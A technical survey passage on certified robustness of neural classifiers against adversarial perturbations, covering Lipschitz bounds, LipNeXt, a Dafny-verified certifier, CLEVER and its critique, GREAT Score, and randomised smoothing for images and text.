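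Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the radius in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each layer). For example, halving the weights in ten layers reduces the product bound from 1,024 to 1, but it also divides every score, and therefore the gap m, by 1,024.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, reviews several more precise ways to bound the constant, including convex relaxation and integer programming. These generally take much more computation than multiplying layer norms, so much of the work on large networks has changed the layers instead.

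### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its operator norm is 1. A product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for any number of them in a row. If the activation functions don't stretch distances either, the network is 1-Lipschitz by construction. Its certified radius is then at least m/√2, which takes one forward pass to compute.

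The constraint makes training harder because a 1-Lipschitz network has to produce large gaps between classes without being steep anywhere. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that such models often underfit even small datasets, and that most have had no more than 32 million parameters. Computation was another obstacle. An ordinary training step doesn't keep an orthogonal matrix orthogonal, so earlier designs usually trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal or nearly orthogonal one, often with computationally intensive operations such as matrix inversion.

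LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A (one whose transpose is −A). When the step is small, I + A + A²/2 approximates the exponential well with little computation. The approximation leaves the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, so after each pass through the training data the algorithm replaces each one with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

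An image network must also combine information from neighbouring positions, and most do so with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all L2 distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts, moving a quarter of the channels by one position, divided among four directions, and leaving the rest in place. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255.

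LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, while a ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and so loses the distances between them. LipNeXt has no attention layers because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound. The lack of such a bound is also an obstacle to using the approach on standard language models.

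The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for LipNeXt and two earlier designs. All radii are in L2.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
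| LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt does better at the smallest radius and slightly worse at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset, which they addressed by adding images from a generative model. AOL has the lowest standard accuracy in the table, but at radius 108/255 it beats both LipNeXt models trained without extra data. The best network therefore depends on the radius the user cares about.

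On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LipNeXt has one or two billion parameters. The larger version reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1, which reached 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy. This is a large improvement over the comparable earlier certified accuracy of 14.2%. The improvement at 36/255 is much smaller, since BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and synthetic training images.

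Certified accuracy also kept rising with model size in their tests on 400 ImageNet classes. At a fixed depth of 32 blocks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 blocks raised certified accuracy at the same radius only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### L2 and L-infinity results are not comparable

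The previous section reported a CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 2/255. That result is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's 73.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255, because neither perturbation set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 2/255 gives an L2 change of about 111/255, roughly three times the LipNeXt radius. But an L2 radius of 36/255 permits changing a single value by 36/255, which is 18 times the L-infinity limit.

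An L2 certificate implies an L-infinity certificate with a smaller radius, equal to the L2 radius divided by the square root of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that square root is about 55.4, so an L2 radius of 36/255 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

### A certifier with verified code

Dividing by K gives a sound certificate only if K is not too small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found errors that made K too small in the software for an earlier method called globally robust neural networks. This method trains a network to have a small Lipschitz constant and then uses that constant to certify its predictions.

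One bug was in the code that divided vectors by their length, which added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary vectors, but very short ones shrink at every step, so the estimate of the Lipschitz constant comes out too low. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which has no meaningful effect on the network's true Lipschitz constants. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could use the bug to publish a fragile model that the certifier would report as robust.

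A second bug made the software certify a prediction at any radius when all the scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the border between classes. A third problem was rounding, which could make the calculated Lipschitz constant zero for networks with extremely small weights, so that the software certified every prediction at every radius.

Fixing these errors would still leave a design flaw. The software computes operator norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies MᵀM to a random vector and measures how much M stretches the result. The measured stretch is below the true maximum until the vector has turned towards the direction that M stretches most, so stopping before then makes the certified radius too large.

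Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm, and takes its 2ⁿ-th root. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged shows the difference. Its operator norm is 2.

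| Iterations | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only the values in the last column are safe to use in a certificate.

The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a specification. Here the specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the radius leads to a different class. The program calculates with exact fractions. When it shortens a number to save time, it keeps a bound on the error and adds it back.

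The additional safety reduces certified accuracy very little. On a CIFAR-10 network, the Dafny program certified 35.95% of test images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.141 (36/255). The unverified software certified 0.22 percentage points more on the same network. The program took 19 hours to compute the bounds, but it does this only once per network, and each prediction then takes about eight milliseconds. Its certified accuracy is far below LipNeXt's, mainly because the network classifies only 57.7% of unaltered images correctly. The certifier currently supports only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

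The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms. It also does not account for rounding errors in the network itself, a limitation it shares with most verifiers.

### Estimating the local constant with CLEVER

A bound for the whole network has to allow for its steepest slope anywhere, even far from any realistic image. Around a particular input the network may be much flatter. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the score gap within a distance R of the input, the certified radius is m/L or R, whichever is smaller. Finding L means finding the largest gradient in a region with thousands of dimensions. CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates it from random samples:

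1. Choose a rival class and define g as the predicted class's score minus the rival's.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the input and compute the norm of g's gradient at each.
3. Keep the largest of these norms, and repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the value of g at the original input by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

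For attacks that may aim at any class, the score is the smallest result across all rival classes. For L2 changes, the algorithm uses the L2 norm of the gradient. For L-infinity changes, it adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components, as in the formula for linear classifiers.

The Weibull step is there because the largest gradient in a sample is usually below the true maximum. A theorem in extreme value theory restricts how the maxima of large samples can behave. If the maxima, suitably rescaled, approach a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper endpoint. The probability that a maximum is below y is

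G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a,

where a is the endpoint, b sets the spread and c sets the shape.

Weng and colleagues tested the fit on 11 networks. Depending on the network and target class, the samples were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution for between 93% and 100% of images. This supports the method but doesn't prove that the estimated endpoint is right. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient takes only finitely many values, and the maxima of sampled gradient norms have no limiting distribution of this type. The Weibull curve is therefore an approximation for these networks. If the steepest piece is very small, all the samples may miss it.

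### CLEVER scores compared with attacks

If a CLEVER score is larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, it is definitely wrong as a lower bound. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen class. These are the L2 results for three ImageNet classifiers and random target classes:

| Network | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack distance |
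|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The averages are in the right order, but almost a quarter of the individual scores for Inception-v3 are too high. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. They reported 33 average L2 scores across all 11 networks and three ways of choosing the target, and five were above the attack's average distance. The true number of failures could be higher, because a better attack might have found closer adversarial examples.

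The L-infinity scores were much more conservative. On ResNet-50, for example, the average score for random targets was 0.002, while the average distance for the best attack was 0.012. No L-infinity score on the ImageNet networks exceeded the attack distance.

CLEVER improved on an older estimator that uses the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the older method gave an average L2 radius of 2.497, although the attack succeeded at 0.372. CLEVER gave 0.146. On large networks, one batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds on a single GPU, so 500 batches would take 24 to 74 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

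### Goodfellow's objection

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that gradient masking, a well-known cause of misleading attack tests, also makes CLEVER misleading. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist.

His counterexample starts with any fragile classifier g. Before an image enters g, a staircase function rounds each pixel up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files already store brightness in steps of this size, so the new classifier behaves almost exactly like g and is just as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on a jump. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is also zero and the score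 is the maximum possible.

CLEVER's theory requires a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which make the constant finite. As the ramps get narrower, the true constant grows, but the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient becomes arbitrarily small, so the estimated constant is more likely to be zero.

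Masking can also happen by accident. A sigmoid unit, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, becomes so flat for large inputs that a computer may round its gradient to zero. CLEVER cannot detect this, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

Flat regions may explain one of Weng and colleagues' results. They tested an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose output stops rising above a set level, so the gradient there is zero. With the least likely class as the target, the average L2 CLEVER score was 3.312, more than twice the 1.257 for the same type of network with ordinary ReLUs. The attack distances hardly differed, at 2.349 and 2.377, so the attack showed no matching gain in robustness. Weng and colleagues did not test whether flat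 regions were the cause.

### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score is a tool for network designers, who know how their model processes an image. A designer who knows about the staircase can use backward pass differentiable approximation, which applies the staircase when running the network but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients. This is reasonable because the staircase barely changes its input.

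They tested the technique on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel to three bits, and the other applied JPEG compression. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 with bit reduction and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither kind of preprocessing inflated it.

They also argued that accidental masking should be less of a problem. CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids the flat parts of the final softmax layer, and it samples many points around the input, so it is likely to escape a small flat area.

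The reply solves the problem for masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user could get reasonable estimates by removing the staircase. He was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed, and the reply provides no test for that. Sampling more points doesn't help either when the function is flat almost everywhere. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a metric for the extent of gradient masking in a network, which could serve as a warning.

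The same reply introduced a second version of CLEVER, which uses the gradient at the input and an estimate of the greatest curvature nearby. It gave higher scores than the first version for some images and lower scores for others. Goodfellow's staircase example has no curvature between its jumps, so this version would fail on it in the same way.

### Uses of an estimated lower bound

A CLEVER score can't count towards certified accuracy, because it isn't guaranteed to be below the true distance. It can still help to judge an attack, as Weng and colleagues suggest. If the attack distance is much larger than the score, a stronger attack may exist and is worth looking for. The score can also help to compare versions of a network, as long as the changes between them don't affect how informative the gradients are.

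Low scores are more trustworthy than high ones. The true Lipschitz constant for a region can't be smaller than the largest gradient sampled there, so dividing the gap by that gradient gives an upper limit on what this certificate could prove for a region of that size. If the limit is too low to be useful, proving a tighter Lipschitz bound for the same region won't help. The network may still be robust, but showing it would require a smaller region or another method, such as bound propagation.

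### GREAT Score

Some later scores don't use gradients at all. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, generate artificial images with a generative model and run the classifier on each one. If p is the confidence in the correct class and q is the highest confidence in any other class, the score for an image is

√(π/2) × max(p − q, 0).

The GREAT Score is the average over the generated images. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider can compute it for an online service. Li and colleagues used it to audit several facial recognition services. They also found that its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models agreed closely with the ranking from a strong set of attacks, and that the score took up to 2,000 times less computation than the attacks on CIFAR-10.

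The paper describes the score as a certified lower bound on the average minimum L2 distance for images from the generator. A second theorem gives the number of images needed for a reliable average. For example, it requires about 32,000 images for the sample average to be within 0.1 of the true average with 95% probability. This theorem concerns only sampling error, so it doesn't establish that the average is a lower bound on robustness.

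GREAT Score doesn't use gradients, so it avoids Goodfellow's counterexample, which relies on flat gradients. But it has a related weakness, because its formula doesn't measure how quickly the classifier's outputs change between images. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a confidence of 0.6. The score for that image is 0.25. Multiplying the model's raw outputs by 10 before converting them into probabilities raises the confidence to 0.983 and the score to 1.21, but the model still classifies every input as before, so its robustness hasn't changed.

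The formula therefore can't guarantee a lower bound for an arbitrary classifier without a further condition on how steep the classifier is. The Lipschitz certificate bounds this steepness, and CLEVER estimates it. Li and colleagues also offer a calibrated version, which uses the distances of known adversarial examples to adjust the conversion into probabilities. This can make the ranking of models more useful, but the result then depends on the attack used to obtain those distances.

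## Statistical certificates from random noise

A Lipschitz certificate is only useful if the classifier is fairly flat, meaning that its outputs change slowly as the input changes, and most networks aren't. Randomised smoothing can make any classifier flatter. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier (the base classifier) on each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. Nearby inputs produce almost the same mix of noisy copies, so the vote shares can change only slowly between them. This is true for any base classifier, including one far too large for a verifier to check.

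The certificate covers only the vote, so the base classifier on its own has no guarantee. The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a deep network.

### The first certificate from noise

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, based their certificate on a privacy standard for databases. A randomised computation A is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its results. For databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of results,

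P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as a database and its pixels as records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, then averages the network's class scores over many runs. A permitted change to the image can change each average by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The leading class therefore stays ahead if its average is more than e^(2ε) times the next-highest average, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the required ratio is 2.72, so averages of 0.7 and 0.2 meet the condition, but 0.6 and 0.3 do not.

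PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet-sized networks. Its bound is sound but loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest L2 radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

### The certified radius

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value of an input x, and the base classifier assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves x by a distance d, all the noisy copies move with it. To certify the vote, we need the lowest share that class A could have after the move, for any base classifier that gave it the share p before.

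Moving the cloud makes some points more likely and others less likely. Class A loses the most votes if the classifier assigns it the points whose probability falls by the largest factor and assigns the rest to a rival. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on a point's position along the direction of the move, so the worst possible classifier has a flat border perpendicular to that direction.

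This reduces the problem to one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For class A to have the share p, the flat border must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the input a distance d towards the border reduces the share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which is more than one half as long as d is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. A change of size 0.4 leaves class A with at least 68% of the votes.

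For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the border. In the first section's example, the point (2, 1) was 0.8 from the border. Noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 94.5% of the copies on the same side, so the formula gives 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.945) = 0.8. A deep network's border is usually curved, so the vote may be robust well beyond R. But Cohen and colleagues prove that certifying a larger L2 ball requires knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

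Smoothing also provides the small Lipschitz constant that multiplying layer norms, discussed in the previous section, usually fails to give. If a class's vote share is s(x), the function Φ⁻¹(s(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

With more than two classes, a bound on the runner-up's share q can increase the radius to

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.04, the general formula gives a radius of 0.76. The usual procedure assumes all the remaining votes go to one rival, which gives 0.64 again. It also certifies nothing when the leader has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, although the general formula would give a radius of 0.18.

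### Certification from samples

Cohen and colleagues' procedure estimates p by running the base classifier on random copies:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Classify n new copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from this count.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

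The copies in step 2 must be new because a class can win the first round partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share.

The bound in step 3 is the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability. If k of n independent trials succeed, the lower end is the success probability p at which k or more successes have probability α, the permitted error. For nine successes in ten trials and α = 0.05, the lower end is 0.606, which gives a radius of only 0.13 when σ = 0.5. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 even at α = 0.001, and the radius is 0.63 for the same σ.

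The permitted error applies to each input separately, so at α = 0.001, a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their result approximate certified accuracy, though they found that correcting for these errors makes a negligible difference.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. The table gives the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

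| Copies, all with the same class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Even a classifier that assigns every input the same class, and whose true radius is therefore infinite, gets a certified radius of at most 1.91 from 100,000 noisy copies. Ten times as much computation raises this limit by only 0.26.

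### Prediction and abstention

A user who needs only the class, and not a radius, can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns the leading class if a statistical test shows that it is really ahead of the runner-up, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and 65% of the predictions were correct.

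An attacker can exploit abstention, because the certificate doesn't guarantee that the system gives an answer. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can't alter which class wins the true vote, but it can bring that class's share down to just over one half. The prediction procedure will then often abstain.

The noise must also be unpredictable. An attacker who knew which random numbers the system would use could look for a change that works against those particular noisy copies, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

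### The choice of σ

More noise increases the certified radius for a given vote share, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. These are Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, with the best σ for each L2 radius and 100,000 copies per image:

| σ | Standard accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
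| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. With σ = 0.25, sampling limits the certified radius to 0.95, so no image could be certified at radius 1.0, however well the network classified it.

Enlarging an image from 56 to 224 pixels per side turns each original pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over the block divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. Engineers can therefore use a larger σ at higher resolution, although the formula for R doesn't include the number of pixels.

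### Certified accuracy on images

Smoothing requires a base classifier that still works on noisy images, and ordinary training doesn't produce one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tested standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4% for a network trained on clean images and 63.4% for one trained on noisy images.

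Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, avoids this special training by putting a noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. The two models together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. Later versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, for the denoising.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for a system of this kind with a large vision transformer as the classifier. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy was 51.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.2% at radius 0.75, compared with 47.6% and 41.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. The denoised system used 10,000 copies per image and the ResNet used 2,000, and the classifiers also differed in design and size, so the gain isn't due to denoising alone.

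Lin and colleagues compared several methods at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples. All the networks in the table had training on noisy images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing (2019) | 41.4% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Ensemble of networks (2022) | 48.4% | 29.5% | 50.1% | 39.6% |
| UCAN (2025) | 78.4% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 50.1% |

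*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) presents UCAN, a method that applies different amounts of noise to different pixels. The certified region is an ellipsoid, wider in the directions with more noise. If two pixels have noise of 0.25 and 1.0 and the vote share is 0.9, the region extends 0.32 in the first direction and 1.28 in the second. Only the smaller number is an L2 certified radius, because an attacker can choose the direction.

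The theorem behind UCAN also assumes that an image and its altered version receive the same noise distribution. One variant chooses the noise separately for each certification, so it needs an extra proof, which Hong and colleagues say they provide. UCAN's CIFAR-10 figures are so far above the others that they need independent confirmation, including a check that each radius is that of the largest ball inside the region.

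On ImageNet, even the 2019 result of 37% at radius 1 is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, but LipNeXt runs its network once per image and has no sampling error.

### Computing cost

In 2019, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one GPU. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test set would take 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them, so their 49% certified accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

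Some of this computation can be avoided without weakening the guarantee. A 2024 method uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often they are checked, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of that of standard smoothing.

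### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, replaces the runs on noisy images with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the last hidden layer responds to very small changes. It assumes that this response is linear, so Gaussian noise in the image produces approximately Gaussian class scores. It approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound and the formula σΦ⁻¹(p).

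The method takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, it reduced the time for one network from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues state that the method preserves the formal guarantee. It keeps the formula and the control of sampling error, but the samples come from the approximating distribution rather than from the network's votes on noisy images, and the radius includes no allowance for the difference. Their theorem bounds the distance between the Gaussian and Dirichlet approximations when the scores vary little, with a constant of unknown size, but it does not bound the error from treating the network as linear.

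That error can be large. The linear approximation is meant for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 has a typical L2 length of about 28. Suppose a classifier with one input feature gives class A only within 0.2 of the clean value, and its scores are almost flat there. The linear approximation would predict that this noise hardly ever changes the class, but 69% of the noisy copies would fall outside the interval and be classified differently.

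Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens on real images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on clean images, Laplace-bridged smoothing gives a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0, while direct sampling gives the 8.4% mentioned above. A certificate at radius 0 means only that more than half of the noisy copies get the reported class. With 100,000 copies, direct sampling would detect nearly every such majority above about 50.5%. If both tests used the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, then for about three quarters of the images Laplace-bridged smoothing certified a majority that does not exist.

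The certificate doesn't hold for the approximate classifier either. Cohen and colleagues' theorem depends on averaging one fixed function over overlapping noise distributions. Laplace-bridged smoothing makes a new linear approximation at every input, so nothing limits how quickly its output changes between inputs. Its radii are therefore estimates, like CLEVER scores, and should not count towards certified accuracy.

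### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues also replace most of the sampling, but they prove a weaker guarantee. A prediction passes their proxy certificate if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the input is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images that resemble those the system will receive.

Before deployment, the algorithm runs the full smoothing certificate on every calibration image. It then sets the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that failed. The number it may approve depends on the radius r and on the permitted rate of false approvals, α. In the basic version, with n calibration images, the condition is

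(1 + number of failed images approved)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

To meet the condition with α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and 500 calibration images, the proxy can approve at most 12 failed images at radius 0.14 and only one at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75, the right-hand side is about 0.0008, so meeting the condition would take about 1,200 calibration images even if the proxy approved none of the failures. The basic version therefore has no result at that radius, but a version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image does.

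In use, the system takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the class and runs one more copy for the proxy. That is 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000. The following results are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5:

| Radius | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | Observed false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.25% |
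| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.26% |

Like the original guarantee, the proxy works with any classifier and allows for the worst change within the radius, but it no longer assures anything about an individual image. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that, averaged over future images, calibration sets and noise, at most 5% of inputs are altered so that their prediction changes but are still approved. The rate can be higher for a particular class or calibration set. For the vision transformer at radius 0, the observed rate was 5.79%.

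The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved only 29% of images, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be false, although the observed rate was far lower. The guarantee also requires future clean images to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who controls which images arrive, only one who alters each image.

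Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing a large dataset. A system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At radius 0.14, this raises the share of approved images from 56% to 72%, but it also raises the average number of runs to 829. The combined guarantee is still only marginal, because the system does not recheck the images that the proxy approves.

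### L-infinity changes

Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies L2 balls. Hong and colleagues list the corresponding L-infinity radius as

σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where d is the number of input values. This is the conversion from L2 to L-infinity described in the previous section. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the L-infinity radius is about 3/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where d is 150,528, it is 0.4/255, less than one brightness level.

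Adding more noise is impractical. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet corresponds to an L2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that L2 radius would require noise with σ = 3.2 even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

Other kinds of noise can have L-infinity formulas that don't contain d. One in Hong and colleagues' list has a density that falls exponentially with the largest change to any pixel, and its radius is λ log(1/(2(1 − p))), where λ sets the scale. But the typical largest change is about dλ, so the noise grows with the number of pixels unless λ shrinks. On CIFAR-10, keeping the typical largest change near 1 gives a radius of only 0.13/255 at p = 0.9, which is smaller than the radius from Gaussian noise.

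### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, but the argument only requires two noise distributions to overlap. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out this general form, which allows discrete noise. The noise can also be applied to training labels, to certify a prediction against an attacker who changes a few of them.

For text, one simple kind of noise deletes each token independently with probability q. If an attacker inserts r tokens, the noise deletes all of them with probability q^r, and what remains then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original text. A class with a share p of the original votes therefore keeps a share of at least q^r × p. For q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this bound is 0.505 after six insertions and 0.454 after seven, so the certificate, which requires more than half the votes, covers six.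 At this noise level, the classifier receives only about a tenth of the tokens.

The direction of the change also matters because a deployed system receives the text after any attack. If the attacker inserted tokens, getting back to the original means deleting them, so a certificate for the received text must cover deletions. L2 changes don't raise this problem, because L2 distance is the same in both directions.

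Zargarbashi and colleagues tested smoothing and their proxy on AG-News, news texts in four topic classes, with RoBERTa, a small language model, as the base classifier. The full certificate covers edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and substituted tokens, while the proxy covers only insertions.

| Changed tokens | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy |
|---|---|---|
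| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

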